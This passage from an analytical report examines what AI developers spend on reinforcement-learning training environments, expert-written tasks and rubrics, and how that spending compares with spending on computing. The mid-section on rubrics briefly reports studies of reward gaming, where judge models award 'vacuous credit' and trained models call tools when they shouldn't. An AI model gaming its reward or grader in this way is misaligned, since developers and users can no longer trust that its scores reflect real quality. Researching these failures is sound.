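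| Copy of a website | about $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 | one interviewee |
| One task | $200–2,000 | several interviewees |
| One very complex software engineering task | up to $20,000, rarely | interviewees |
| One contract | $300,000–500,000 | one researcher at a smaller developer |
| One contract, per quarter | often $1 million or more | one founder |
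| Exclusive rights | 4–5 times the non-exclusive price | two founders, independently |

Website copies are cheap because startups hire programmers overseas to imitate sites such as DoorDash. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them to train its ChatGPT Agent to use the web. Three hundred at $20,000 each would cost $6 million, far less than the billions that developers spend on experts. But one researcher at a developer complained to Barber and Denain that sellers let AI throw together buggy websites that are useless for training.

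Tasks can easily cost more together than the software they run in, since one copy of a spreadsheet program, for example, might support hundreds of them. If the software costs $100,000 and the developer orders 300 tasks at $1,000 each, tasks make up three quarters of the $400,000 bill. The share would be 94% with a $20,000 website and half with a $300,000 copy of Slack. Programming environments differ because each is often a snapshot of one software project with a single task attached, which costs relatively little to set up.

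The tasks in a training environment have to be written by people who know the work, so developers who buy environments may be paying largely for expert labour. The price does not measure how much of the experts' knowledge ends up in the product.

The premium for exclusive rights is about what one would expect if a seller could otherwise sell the same thing to four or five developers. Most startups sell exclusively, according to Kourabi and Patel. Barber and Denain don't specify whether the range of $200 to $2,000 refers to exclusive or shared deals, which makes it harder to interpret. The same task might cost $400 when several developers share it and $2,000 when one developer has exclusive rights.

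### Anthropic's billion dollars

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. The figure has been widely repeated. Dataconomy made the stronger claim that Anthropic reportedly planned to allocate the money.

Four months later, Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* (2026) gave a much smaller estimate of Anthropic's spending, tens of millions of dollars a year across vendors of coding and computer-use environments, but still called Anthropic the biggest buyer in the market. Wing, a venture capital firm, doesn't explain how it arrived at the estimate. It also led a funding round for Bespoke Labs, which sells environments, according to *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026). Investors gain when other people expect a market to grow quickly, so Wing's forecast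 that spending would grow three to five times into 2026 deserves more suspicion than its low starting estimate.

The starting point also fits other reports. Kourabi and Patel believed in January 2026 that Anthropic was working with more than a dozen environment companies. Twelve contracts at $1 million a quarter each come to $48 million a year.

The two figures differ by a factor of ten or more, but they can both be right. Wing estimated what Anthropic already paid outside vendors in two fields, while the billion was a sum under discussion for the year ahead. The billion may also have included environments for other kinds of work, Anthropic's own engineers, and tasks from companies like Surge and Mercor, which Wing may not have counted as environment vendors.

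Spending $1 billion all at once in 2025 would also have been strange for Anthropic. At $200 to $2,000 per task, that buys 500,000 to five million tasks. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from the code-sharing site GitHub to train its V3.2 model, according to Kourabi and Patel, so Anthropic would have been buying at least 20 times as many. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) guessed that Anthropic spent around $6 billion in total in 2025. He thought a developer could reasonably spend a twentieth of its budget on environments, which for Anthropic would have been $300 million.

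But Anthropic has grown since then. Its computing and infrastructure expenses rose from $4.4 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $18.8 billion in the same months of 2026, according to Sacra. Spending a billion dollars on environments is therefore much more plausible in 2026 than it was in 2025.

Sellers' revenue gives some idea of whether Anthropic spent that money. The clearest figure is from Fleet, a two-year-old startup that sells copies of workplace software. Its annualised revenue went from $1 million in late 2025 to more than $60 million in 2026, according to The Information. Fleet calculates this figure by multiplying its latest quarter's revenue by four, so it took in about $15 million in three months. Most environment startups had no more than three customers in January. If Fleet still has no more than three, they pay it an average of at least $20 million a year each. Wing's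 figure of "tens of millions" for all of Anthropic's purchases in two fields was probably out of date within months.

Fleet is unlikely to be typical, though. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 environment companies, most of them with fewer than 20 employees. If 35 companies each had two customers paying $1 million a quarter, they would take in $280 million a year. The expert-data vendors' revenue from environments is harder to estimate because they don't separate it from their other revenue. Mercor and Surge will probably collect about $3 billion this year. If between a tenth and a third of that is for environments and the tasks in them, it adds $300 million to $1 billion. Some of this money is also in the total for expert data, because an accountant who writes spreadsheet tasks is producing both expert data and part of an environment.

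That puts developers' combined spending through vendors in 2026 at very roughly $1 billion, though it could easily be half or twice that. On these figures, Anthropic probably didn't spend $1 billion with outside environment companies in the year after the report. It may have come closer counting its own staff and everything it bought from Mercor and Surge. Fortune (2026) gives a much larger figure in a photo caption, an $11.6 billion "global reinforcement learning market", but doesn't explain what that market includes. The known environment sellers' total sales are far smaller.

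### Should a task cost as much as the computing?

Mechanize, a startup that sells software engineering tasks, has argued that developers should pay far more for each one. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) bases this argument on an estimate of how much computing a developer uses on a task after buying it.

They begin with the length of an attempt. A model working on SWE-bench Verified, an older test made of real software bugs, produced about 20,000 tokens per task. By August 2025, in Mechanize's own experience, advanced training tasks took about 100,000. Lengths had been growing about fivefold a year, so Erdil and colleagues expected 500,000 tokens a year later. For the price they used the $15 per million tokens that xAI charged customers for its Grok 4 model, on the grounds that xAI could otherwise have sold the same computing at that rate. One attempt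 then costs

$$500{,}000 \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$7.50$$

With 64 attempts in a group, a single training run costs $480 per task. Developers use a task more than once, in experiments as well as in the final run, and Erdil and colleagues assume five uses:

$$\$7.50 \times 64 \times 5 = \$2{,}400$$

They concluded that a developer who spends $2,400 on computing for a task would be foolish to spend only $100 on the task, because the saving is small and a bad task wastes the money spent on computing. They predicted that within about a year developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task, and would switch from automatically generated tasks and low-paid contractors to full-time experts who spend months on the work.

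The basic logic is sound, because expensive computing makes expensive tasks more attractive. Suppose a developer can choose between a task for $100 and a better one for $1,000. With $2,400 of computing on top, the totals are $2,500 and $3,400, so the better task is worth buying if it teaches the model 36% more. With only $50 of computing, the totals are $150 and $1,050, and the better task would have to teach seven times as much. But this doesn't show that the two costs should be about equal. Erdil and colleagues' comparison of cheap tasks to cheap tyres on a Ferrari doesn't show it either, since even good tyres cost less than the car. How much to spend on tasks depends on how much better a task gets as its price goes up.

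Greenblatt agreed with the direction of the argument, but wrote in a comment under his own post that Mechanize overstated likely spending on the average environment "by maybe 10x or more". He thought developers would also train on plenty of smaller tasks that need far fewer tokens. He added that the price customers pay for tokens can easily be three times what the computing costs the developer. He expected total spending on environments to be about a tenth of spending on computing for reinforcement learning, because developers already know how to buy more computing in bulk, but nobody can increase the supply of good environments as quickly.

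Another commenter, jsd, replied that 500,000 tokens wasn't especially high for hard programming tasks, which often use millions. Greenblatt accepted that looking only at the hardest tasks would close a decent part of the gap, but his objection was mainly about the average.

The estimate is very sensitive to its inputs. Erdil and colleagues attribute the group size of 64 to DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek's paper gives 16. Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned 64 or 128 attempts, so Mechanize's number is reasonable despite the incorrect citation.

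| Assumptions | Cost per attempt | Attempts | Computing per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanize, lengths in August 2025 | $1.50 | 64 × 5 | $480 |
| Mechanize, lengths expected a year later | $7.50 | 64 × 5 | $2,400 |
| The same, with DeepSeek's group size | $7.50 | 16 × 5 | $600 |
| The same as Mechanize's forecast, at a third of the token price | $2.50 | 64 × 5 | $800 |
| Greenblatt, for a hard programming task | $0.10–1 | 100–1,000 | $10–1,000 |

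In early 2026, about halfway through Mechanize's forecast period, prices were between the two positions. A price of $2,000 per task was close to Mechanize's prediction, and $200 was about a tenth of it. Developers' average spending per training task must be lower than the average vendor price, because many tasks don't come from vendors.

Developers can get programming tasks almost for free. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, which started with 450,000 proposed code changes from public software projects. A language model worked out how to install each project, and a program then ran the project's tests before and after the change. A change became a task if at least one test failed before it, all the failing tests passed after it, and nothing else broke. This produced 21,336 tasks, from fewer than 5% of the proposed changes, and no one had to write them by hand. Buying that many at $200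 to $2,000 each would have cost between $4 million and $43 million. Developers can also have a model add bugs to working code, which gives them as many tasks as they like, though not necessarily good ones.

Greenblatt was therefore probably closer to right about the average task, but Mechanize may still be right about the best tasks, which developers can't get by searching GitHub.

### Who builds them

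Investors have funded much of this market's growth. Deeptune raised $43 million in March 2026 to build what it calls training gyms for jobs such as accounting and customer support. Patronus AI raised $50 million in June, Bespoke Labs announced $40 million in July, and Plato raised $16 million in October. Fleet was in talks for at least another $50 million, at a valuation of about $750 million. Including Fleet's proposed round, the total for the five companies is around $200 million. Bespoke simulates whole firms, including their code, support tickets, email and Slack threads, so that models can practise jobs that take hours or days. Plato will use part of its money to pay professionals to rebuild their own jobs as simulations.

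Developers benefit from having so many startups to buy from. According to Kourabi and Patel, Anthropic is often a new company's first customer and sometimes advises it on how to build environments. They think Anthropic wants a wide choice of interchangeable suppliers to keep prices down, and they point out that investors then cover some of the suppliers' costs. If so, environments may now sell for less than they cost to make. Anthropic has to manage all these suppliers, however, and Kourabi and Patel believe it now makes most of them build to a common technical standard.

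The companies that sell expert data have also started making training environments. Surge set up a separate internal organisation for them in 2025, and Scale AI began building them after it lost work from Google and OpenAI. In February 2026 Mercor acquired Sepal AI, which makes environments as well as training data and tests, according to *Mercor Acquires Sepal AI* (2026) by Orrick, the law firm that advised Mercor on the deal.

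In July Mercor bought Deeptune for an undisclosed price, about three months after Deeptune's funding round closed. Mercor's founder, Brendan Foody, had put his own money into that round, and he said a possible acquisition was in many ways his main reason for investing (Lazarus, 2026, *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*). Mercor was already a Deeptune customer, and each company had something the other lacked. Deeptune had copied hundreds of business applications, from spreadsheets to Salesforce, and Mercor had experts who were already writing tasks and graders.

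Foody told Lazarus that Mercor already leads the market for environments. He gave no revenue figure for them, so outsiders can't check this, but it's plausible because Mercor is so much bigger than any of the specialists. One founder told Barber and Denain that the advantage of the large data vendors is that "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a large order faster than a developer could hire the people itself. After the purchase, Mercor can sell a developer both a copy of a hospital records system and the work of the doctor who writes tasks for it. The developer may then record all of this as spending on environments, even if most of the money goes to the doctor and her colleagues.

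Another vendor, micro1, announced in October that it would spend $1 billion on data from companies to build practice environments that resemble real businesses. This planned spending is micro1's own, so it doesn't count as spending by developers, though micro1 presumably hopes to recover the money from them. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers have acquired failed startups for their private code, which can be turned into tasks that no rival has.

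Developers also build environments themselves, and a founder told Barber and Denain that this had become substantially more common. Building in-house saves them the vendor's margin and keeps their plans private. For some subjects, especially AI research, the developer's own staff are the experts. Totals based on vendors' revenue also leave out the work of these staff.

Some developers get help from the companies whose software they want to copy. Anthropic works with Benchling, which makes software for biology laboratories, and OpenAI works with Shopify and Stripe on shopping. Barber and Denain think these partners probably help to build environments or tasks, though the terms are private. Other software companies resist. Amazon blocks most AI agents from its site, and Google has made products like Gmail harder for outsiders to scrape, and therefore to imitate.

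Google doesn't need a copy of a spreadsheet program, because it owns Sheets. Kourabi and Patel think Google's knowledge of how hundreds of millions of people use Sheets, Docs and Drive could be very valuable for training, and that internal politics are part of the reason Google hasn't used it.

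## How much human knowledge a training environment contains

A model trained in a copy of a spreadsheet program learns to make a pivot table by trying until something works, not from an accountant's worked examples. The environment itself still contains human knowledge, so the roughly $1 billion a year that developers spend on environments doesn't measure how far they have moved away from it. For the same reason, the larger sum they spend on expert data understates how much human knowledge they still need.

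A model can rely on people in three ways, and a training environment removes only some of them. People may supply the model's starting behaviour, meaning what it can do before practice begins. They may define success by writing the grader or the rules behind it. They may also limit what the model can learn, because practice improves only the skills that the environment exercises and the grader rewards.

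In *The RL Environment Land Grab*, a talk for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Zhan describes all the startups in this trade as "selling human feedback in a simulator". Zhan is a venture capitalist and prefers companies that learn from physical experiments. The description fits most of what the startups sell, but the amount and kind of human feedback vary a lot.

| Case | Starting behaviour | What counts as success | What limits the learning |
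|---|---|---|---|
| Board game | Random moves | The rules of the game | The game itself and the computing available |
| Code repository with tests | Human text and code from pretraining | The programmers' tests | Qualities that the tests don't measure |
| Legal memo with a rubric | Human text, including legal writing | A lawyer's criteria, which a model applies | Arguments that the lawyer didn't list |
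| Office simulation | Human text, sometimes demonstrations | The analysts' answers | The analysts' tasks and the simulated data |
| Environment from an AI model | Human text, sometimes another model's rollouts | A model's code and judgements | What the generating model can imagine and check |
| Real use | A model that people have already trained | Users' reactions | What users ask for and recognise as good |

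### Rules and tests

Training on board games comes closest to learning without people. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, started with random moves and improved by playing against itself. People supplied the rules, which define checkmate but don't explain how to reach it. The program became far stronger than any human player.

Few other activities have rules like that. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton points out that in games and mathematics we already know exactly what each move leads to. A chess program can compute the next position, and the proof checker Lean can compute the next state of a proof. Success in mathematics is therefore judged in a similar way to success in chess, but a language model doesn't start without knowledge of mathematics, because it has already read a great many proofs.

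A code repository depends more on people. Suppose a calendar program loses every reminder set for 29 February, and the project's tests check whether such reminders appear. One rollout adds a special case for leap years, and another rewrites the whole date calculation. Both pass and score 1, so the model can be rewarded for a fix that none of the programmers would have thought of. But a researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions can pass the same unit tests while some of them make better engineering trade-offs. A grader that only runs the tests doesn't give those better solutions a higher reward. The model might still pick up good design from the code it saw in pretraining, but it wouldn't learn it from these tasks.

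### A lawyer's rubric

Legal work has no equivalent of a test suite, so somebody has to use their judgement to define success. In a hypothetical task, an employee in California asks whether a clause in her contract prevents her from joining a competitor. A lawyer writes a rubric for grading the memo that answers her question. It gives 5 points for explaining that California law voids most such clauses, 3 for dealing with the contract's choice of another state's law, and 2 for a warning about trade secrets. It deducts 5 points for citing a case that doesn't exist.

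*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the general form of the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \cdot s(c_k, x, y)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ is the memo, $c_k$ is one criterion and $w_k$ is its weight. In the simplest version, $s$ is 1 if the memo meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. A two-page memo that opens with the answer and a ten-page memo that goes through the contract line by line both score 10 if they cover all three points. Either one scores 8 if it leaves out trade secrets.

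The lawyer hasn't shown the model how to research, organise or phrase a memo, so the model could find a method she has never used and meet her criteria more reliably than she does on a busy day. But she has still set the goal, and an excellent argument that isn't in her rubric earns nothing. Training makes such arguments more likely only if they happen to appear in memos that score well for other reasons.

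In practice, the goal also differs slightly from what the rubric's writer wrote, because another model applies the rubric. *MetaRubric* (2026), a study of models trained on medical tasks, uses the term "vacuous credit" for cases where the judging model awards points for information that isn't in the answer. The judging model could still award those points after the researchers removed the required information. Correcting a single wrong award could flip the sign of an answer's advantage, so training may have encouraged answers that it should have discouraged.

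One remedy is to let models write more of the rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which addresses the gaming of rubrics in medical question answering, uses language models to generate the rubric's dimensions and to judge the answers. Doctors then have less to write, but the medical standards still come from people, as they do with the model-written rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards*.

Even a small experiment can contain a lot of expert time. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on part of a set of 402 prompts, which averaged 7.44 expert-curated criteria each, or about 3,000 in total. The average score on the validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, though the real gain is probably smaller, because the researchers used the same prompts to choose the best of ten checkpoints. The judging model cost about $12 for the whole run. If each criterion took an expert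 two minutes, the full set took about 100 hours, which would cost $8,500 at Mercor's average rate of $85 an hour, or around 700 times as much as the judging. A developer can reuse the criteria, so the ratio would shrink with every further run.

### An office full of analysts' questions

An office simulation looks more like a world than a rubric does, and it's easy to forget that people have decided what happens in it. One of Barber and Denain's examples is a copy of a Bloomberg terminal, the financial data service, in which the model has to find the five-year compound annual growth rate for a list of companies. If a company's revenue rose from $100 million to $161 million, the answer is

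$$\left(\frac{161}{100}\right)^{1/5} - 1 \approx 10\%$$

The model can reach this figure by any sequence of clicks. But an analyst may have had to decide whether to count revenue from a business the company bought in the third year, and the grader accepts only the analyst's answer. The model may learn to follow the analyst's convention without learning that it was a choice.

Chakra Labs' *RL Environments are Worthless* argues that developers are really buying tasks, and compares an environment to a book of practice exam questions, which is only as useful as the questions in it. Chakra sells tasks and so has an interest in this argument, but the costs of tasks and software also support it. The paper also explains that sellers copy websites instead of using the real ones because menus and stock change, so an answer that was right in March may be wrong in June. A frozen copy makes grading reliable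 by removing these changes, which are part of what makes the real site difficult.

The analysts also have to keep writing tasks, because existing ones become less useful as the model improves. Chakra finds that developers want tasks that a model solves at least once in five attempts less than 30% of the time. If the attempts are independent, each one has less than about a 7% chance of success.

### Environments that models write

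If a model could also write the tasks and the graders, developers might not need the analysts. Researchers have made real progress toward this.

*Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to build 1,000 environments, starting from the names of 100 popular websites. The model expanded the names into descriptions of everyday applications, such as an online shop. For each application, it wrote ten tasks, created a database to support them, filled the database with invented records, and wrote tools for reading and changing those records. It then wrote code to compare the database before and after an attempt at a task. When code failed to run, a program sent the error message back to GPT-5, which could try up to five times to fix it. This process produced 35,062 tools and 10,000 tasks and cost about $57 per 100 samples. All 1,000 environments therefore probably cost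 under $1,000, which is within the range vendors usually charge for one task.

The researchers trained small open models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family on 526 of these environments and tested them on benchmarks that they hadn't designed the environments for. The 8-billion-parameter model improved on all three:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3 (calling software functions correctly) | 53.8 | 65.9 |
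| BFCLv3, simple tasks only | 53.6 | 80.3 |
| BFCLv3, hard tasks only | 43.9 | 45.0 |
| BFCLv3, resisting made-up function calls | 76.4 | 70.8 |
| τ²-bench (customer service conversations) | 26.4 | 33.5 |
| MCP-Universe (real online services) | 6.7 | 11.2 |

In an experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model, training on only ten environments made the model much worse, probably because it learned the quirks of those ten. Training on a hundred improved it substantially, and training on 526 improved it more.

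Performance on the hard tasks improved by only about one point. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that performance on hard tasks depends on what the model could already do. Those abilities came from Qwen3's earlier training. The model's resistance to made-up function calls fell, probably because of the researchers' choice of reward. The reward encourages the model to use a tool and penalises it for declining, and the model apparently learned to use tools when it shouldn't.

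Wang and colleagues' method uses very little new human labour but draws on a great deal of existing human knowledge. They write that it avoids "human priors" because it needs no existing task sets or software documentation, which is true of the material they fed in. But GPT-5 can describe an online shop because people have written about online shops and programmed them, and OpenAI pays experts to help train its models. The researchers also decided to leave out logins, web browsing and anything that requires clicking through a page.

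It also produced a lot of bugs. Two AI judges examined 100 of the environments and found at least one bug in 74% and 83% of them, but thought the bugs made only 14% and 11.5% of the tasks impossible. Models judged the attempts as well as writing the environments and tasks, with GPT-5 making the final decision on whether an attempt had succeeded, because code alone was too rigid for such imperfect software. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 65.9 on BFCLv3 when trained this way, and 60.0 when trained with a code-only grader.

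*Agent-World* (2026), by researchers at Renmin University of China and ByteDance, stays closer to existing software. It began with real descriptions of online tools, technical documentation, and industry product requirement documents. An AI agent then searched the web for data to fill the environments' databases. This produced 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools.

For some tasks, a program picked a chain of tools that fit together, such as creating an order and then looking up its details. A model ran the chain, recorded the answer, and wrote a question with that answer, along with a rubric. For others, a model wrote the question, a program to solve it, and another program to check solutions. The researchers then had an agent try each task five times and kept the task only if it succeeded at least twice. This removed broken tasks but also any that were too hard for that agent, so a model's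 ability, rather than a person's, partly limited how difficult the tasks could be.

*Agent-World* fine-tuned its models on 40,000 rollouts from a version of ByteDance's Doubao before any reinforcement learning. Some of their later success therefore comes from imitating another model, which had itself learned from people. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 61.8% on τ²-bench and beat other small models trained in generated environments. On MCP-Mark, a harder test with tools such as GitHub and Notion, it scored 8.9%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 53.1%. That gap is hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's summary that its models consistently outperform strong proprietary ones.

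Other projects also rely on what people have already written. *AutoForge* (2025) generates environments from existing descriptions of tools, and *EnvFactory* (2026) has an agent retrieve documentation, technical reports and examples of use before it designs anything. Programmers wrote all of this material for other programmers, and a developer's spending on experts reflects none of it.

It is still unclear how far generated environments can replace paid ones. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) notes that environments built from code work only where someone can specify the domain in a program, which is easier for a shop's stock than for a negotiation. *AutoGym* (2026) warns that when a model writes a task in one pass, models of similar ability can often solve it, however convoluted the wording, which means much of the difficulty is cosmetic. In *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*,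 Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) found established ways to check whether an environment works correctly, but little research on measuring how closely it resembles the real thing. Someone who has worked in a hospital could probably judge whether a simulated records system is realistic, but it's less clear how a model would do so.

### Automation at Mercor

Vendors are automating too. In November 2026, Foody wrote that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models (inference) as on its employees' salaries. Those salaries don't include payments to the experts, who aren't employees.

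Mercor's known accounts give a rough upper bound on its inference spending. In the first half of 2026, it kept about $205 million of its revenue after paying its experts. If it had spent all of that on salaries and inference at Foody's ratio, about $51 million would have gone to salaries and $154 million to inference. That inference figure is well under half of the $410 million paid to experts. Inference could have cost more only if Mercor was losing money or counted some inference spending among its direct costs.

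Foody explains that inference makes Mercor's team better at their jobs. He doesn't specify which tasks it helps with, but checking experts' work is an obvious candidate. A founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't that hard, and that the real difficulty is managing them and controlling the quality of their work. So models seem to be taking over much of the work of managing and checking experts, while the experts remain the larger expense.

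The experts may also be automating some of their own work. A researcher who spoke to Barber and Denain worried about how to make sure that contractors aren't "just using LLMs". A developer that pays a doctor $127 for an hour's work could be getting only a few minutes of the doctor's own thinking, with a chatbot doing the rest.

### Sutton's objection

When Sequoia's interviewer asked Richard Sutton whether synthetic data, which programs or models produce, was a good way past the limits of the internet, he called it "just a big mistake". His reason, which he calls the big world hypothesis, is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, not least because it contains many other agents, so any simulation of it will be tiny and partly wrong. No program can generate accurate data about what an investor is thinking, to use one of his examples, or about how a particular robot's motors will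 wear down.

Khurram Javed, his former student and now his business partner, adds that somebody has to decide which synthetic data is good. To train a drone to navigate by echolocation, like a bat, you first need experts who can work out what the right data would look like. The interviewer replied that self-driving car companies had trained successfully in simulation. Javed asked how many engineers it had taken to build those simulations, and to correct them each time a car met something on the road that didn't match the simulation.

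The results from generated environments are a reasonable reply to Sutton's blunter claim. A model that practised only in invented applications improved its success rate on tasks using real online services from 6.7% to 11.2%. Evidently, a small simulation full of bugs can still teach something useful. But the model still failed nearly nine tenths of those tasks, and using an online service is a much narrower skill than dealing with another person.

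The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data…* suggests that Sutton's objection is weakest in mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. It also describes conflicting research on synthetic text. A 2024 paper by Shumailov and colleagues found that models deteriorate when researchers train them repeatedly on their own output. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and co-authors found that this happens when synthetic text replaces human text, but not when it is added to the human text. Developers can apparently use a lot of synthetic text as long as they keep the human text.

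Javed's argument is stronger than Sutton's. Wang and colleagues automated almost everything, but they still chose which kinds of application to include and which behaviour to reward, and at least one of those choices made the model worse. Javed also concedes that simulation is valuable if the agent builds the simulator from its own experience and corrects it when it is wrong, so he disagrees with the developers mostly about who should correct the simulator.

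### Learning from real use

Sutton and Javed have started a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn this way. They left Keen Technologies, an AI company run by the game programmer John Carmack, in July 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). They want to build a model with a trillion parameters that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. Javed admits that this is impossible with current hardware and hopes it will be feasible in five to ten years.

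The main obstacle is that updating a whole model on one new example tends to damage what it has already learned. Oak Lab wants to give every weight its own learning speed, so that most weights barely change, and to keep adding randomly initialised units for new knowledge. Sutton still sees a role for human knowledge. He told Sequoia Capital that prior knowledge and learning should work together, but that in practice people who favour prior knowledge have neglected learning.

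Javed's example of learning from use today is Tab, the autocomplete feature of the code editor Cursor. Cursor collects data from many users and then updates the model all at once, which avoids the damage from single examples but can't tailor the model to individual users. Tab relies on people in three ways. Its starting behaviour came from human code, its users' reactions define success, and it can hardly learn to make suggestions so unfamiliar that programmers reject them. Cursor's users are also experts by any ordinary standard, but Cursor doesn't pay them for this data.

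Rewards based on experimental results depend less on human judgement. Zhan gives the example of Periodic Labs, which is working on automated discovery of new materials and takes its rewards from experiments. Scientists still choose which property to measure, but their expectations don't affect whether a material conducts electricity at a given temperature.

### Why the two totals don't separate

The split between spending on expert data and spending on environments is therefore a poor measure of how much models learn from people. A model relies on a lawyer to the same extent whether she sells her rubric as a document or attached to a copy of a word processor. The developer will probably record the document as expert data, while the rubric attached to the word processor becomes part of an environment.

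Suppose a developer cancels a $10 million order for lawyers' demonstrations and spends the money on simulated law offices instead. If the vendor of the demonstrations paid out two thirds of its revenue to experts, as Mercor does, lawyers would have received about $6.7 million. If tasks make up three quarters of the cost of the new order, and the seller pays two thirds of that to the people who write them, those people would receive about $5 million. Some of them would be engineers, but most of the legal knowledge would have to come from lawyers. The developer's accounts would show $10 million moving from experts to environments, but pay for the human work behind the demonstrations or tasks would fall by less than $2 million.

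Low spending on experts can also hide a reliance on human knowledge. The 1,000 environments in *Agent World Model* cost almost nothing, but they contain conventions that people developed by designing shopping sites. A developer that switched to environments like these would pay experts much less, but its models would still depend on people for their starting behaviour and, through the model that generated the environments, for their definition of success.

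## Expert data compared with spending on computing and research

Developers spend either about three dollars or a few cents on human data for every dollar they spend on computing, depending on which computing one counts. Zhu and Kang reached the higher figure. Barber and Denain came close to the lower one when they judged that computing costs are far larger than spending on training environments. Both can be right because the two comparisons use very different totals for computing spending.

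### Final runs and everything before them

The smallest of these figures is the cost of the final training run, which includes pretraining and the later stages and produces the model a company releases. Before that run, the developer also pays to test new ideas at various scales, train models it never releases, and generate synthetic data. Spending on research computing covers all of this. Research and development spending is larger still because it also includes researchers' pay and, presumably, data vendors' bills.

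Final training runs are a small part of spending on research computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, 9.6% of it on final runs. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending on research computing when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. MiniMax had spent $141 million over a year, about 22.6% of it on final runs, and Z.ai had spent $216 million, about 12.3% of it on final runs.

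These percentages are rough. Denain and Wu had to assume how efficiently the chips ran and what they cost per hour, and one family of video models accounts for much of MiniMax's total. Without that family, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%. The OpenAI figures also rely on press reports, and Epoch AI calls its estimates of the company's research computing "quite uncertain". But even if the true shares were twice as high, final runs would still account for less than half of the spending.

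### Zhu and Kang's estimate

Zhu and Kang estimated the cost of human data in 2024 by adding up revenue estimates for vendors such as Scale AI, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox. They estimated the cost of computing by adding up published figures for the year's leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, xAI's Grok 2, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Large. The total for human data was about 3.1 times the total for computing.

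Zhu and Kang state that they count only final training runs in their computing costs, and a footnote excludes the research that came before. They don't limit data spending in the same way, because a vendor's revenue for a year includes data that developers used in experiments, unreleased models and tests, as well as data sold to customers who don't train general-purpose models at all. Google was buying from Scale, for example, but they don't name a Google model among those whose computing they counted.

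Scale and Surge together took in about $2.1 billion in 2024, so if human data cost 3.1 times as much as computing, as Zhu and Kang calculate, the computing for all the models cost about $700 million. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI alone spent nearly $500 million on final runs for the models it released from spring 2024 to spring 2025. If final runs were about a tenth of research computing at every developer, as they were at OpenAI, then Zhu and Kang's ratio would put spending on human data at only about 30% of spending on research computing. Computing would then have cost more than three times as much as human data.

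A year's spending on expert data is more fairly compared with spending on research computing than with the cost of the final training run, because data purchases and research computing both include spending on failed attempts as well as on the released model. The cost of the final run is more useful for estimating the cost of copying a finished model, but then the comparison should include only the data that went into that model.

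Zhu and Kang try to compare the cost of human data with the cost of computing in two examples. They put the computing for MiniMax-M1 at $500,000, apparently for reinforcement learning alone, and the number of training examples at about 140,000. If a person had labelled each example for $100, the data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. The second model, SkyRL-SQL, turns plain-language questions into database queries. Its training used $360 of computing and 600 examples. At the same price per example, the data would have cost $60,000, or 167 times as much as the computing.

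Nobody can pretrain a competitive language model for $360, so somebody else had already paid for most of the computing in SkyRL-SQL. MiniMax's listing documents show how much this matters. The same hypothetical $14 million, compared with three different costs at the same company, gives:

| MiniMax's computing | Cost | Hypothetical data bill as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for M1 | $0.5 million | 2,800% |
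| Final runs for models released in 2025 | about $32 million | 44% |
| A year's research computing | $141 million | 10% |

The $14 million estimate may be much too high. A price of $100 is reasonable for an item that a developer commissions from an expert, but DeepSeek took most of its questions from existing exams and contests, and MiniMax may have done something similar. Zhu and Kang point out that data would still cost more than computing in both cases if their estimates were ten times too high, but that margin may not be enough if most of the items were free.

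Zhu and Kang's growth figures are harder to accept. They report that data costs grew by a factor of 88 between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew by a factor of 1.3. Scale alone took in about $335 million in 2023, and 88 times that is $29 billion, more than ten times the revenue anyone has found for 2024. So 88 can't be the growth of total spending. It may be an average of separate companies' growth rates, in which Mercor would outweigh all the others because its annualised revenue was growing from $1 million to $100 million. Zhu and Kang say that Mercor is the main reason for the result and that they don't expect such growth to continue.

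### Two figures of $19 billion

OpenAI is the only large American developer whose research costs are known in any detail. Two of its best-known numbers are easy to confuse because both are about $19 billion.

OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, up from $7.81 billion in 2024, according to audited accounts reported in Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026). People familiar with the matter confirmed the numbers to the Financial Times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026). Of the $19.18 billion, $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, most likely for training models, Zitron believes. The other $8.6 billion has to cover researchers' pay, computing from other suppliers and any expert data, but Zitron's breakdown doesn't list data separately.

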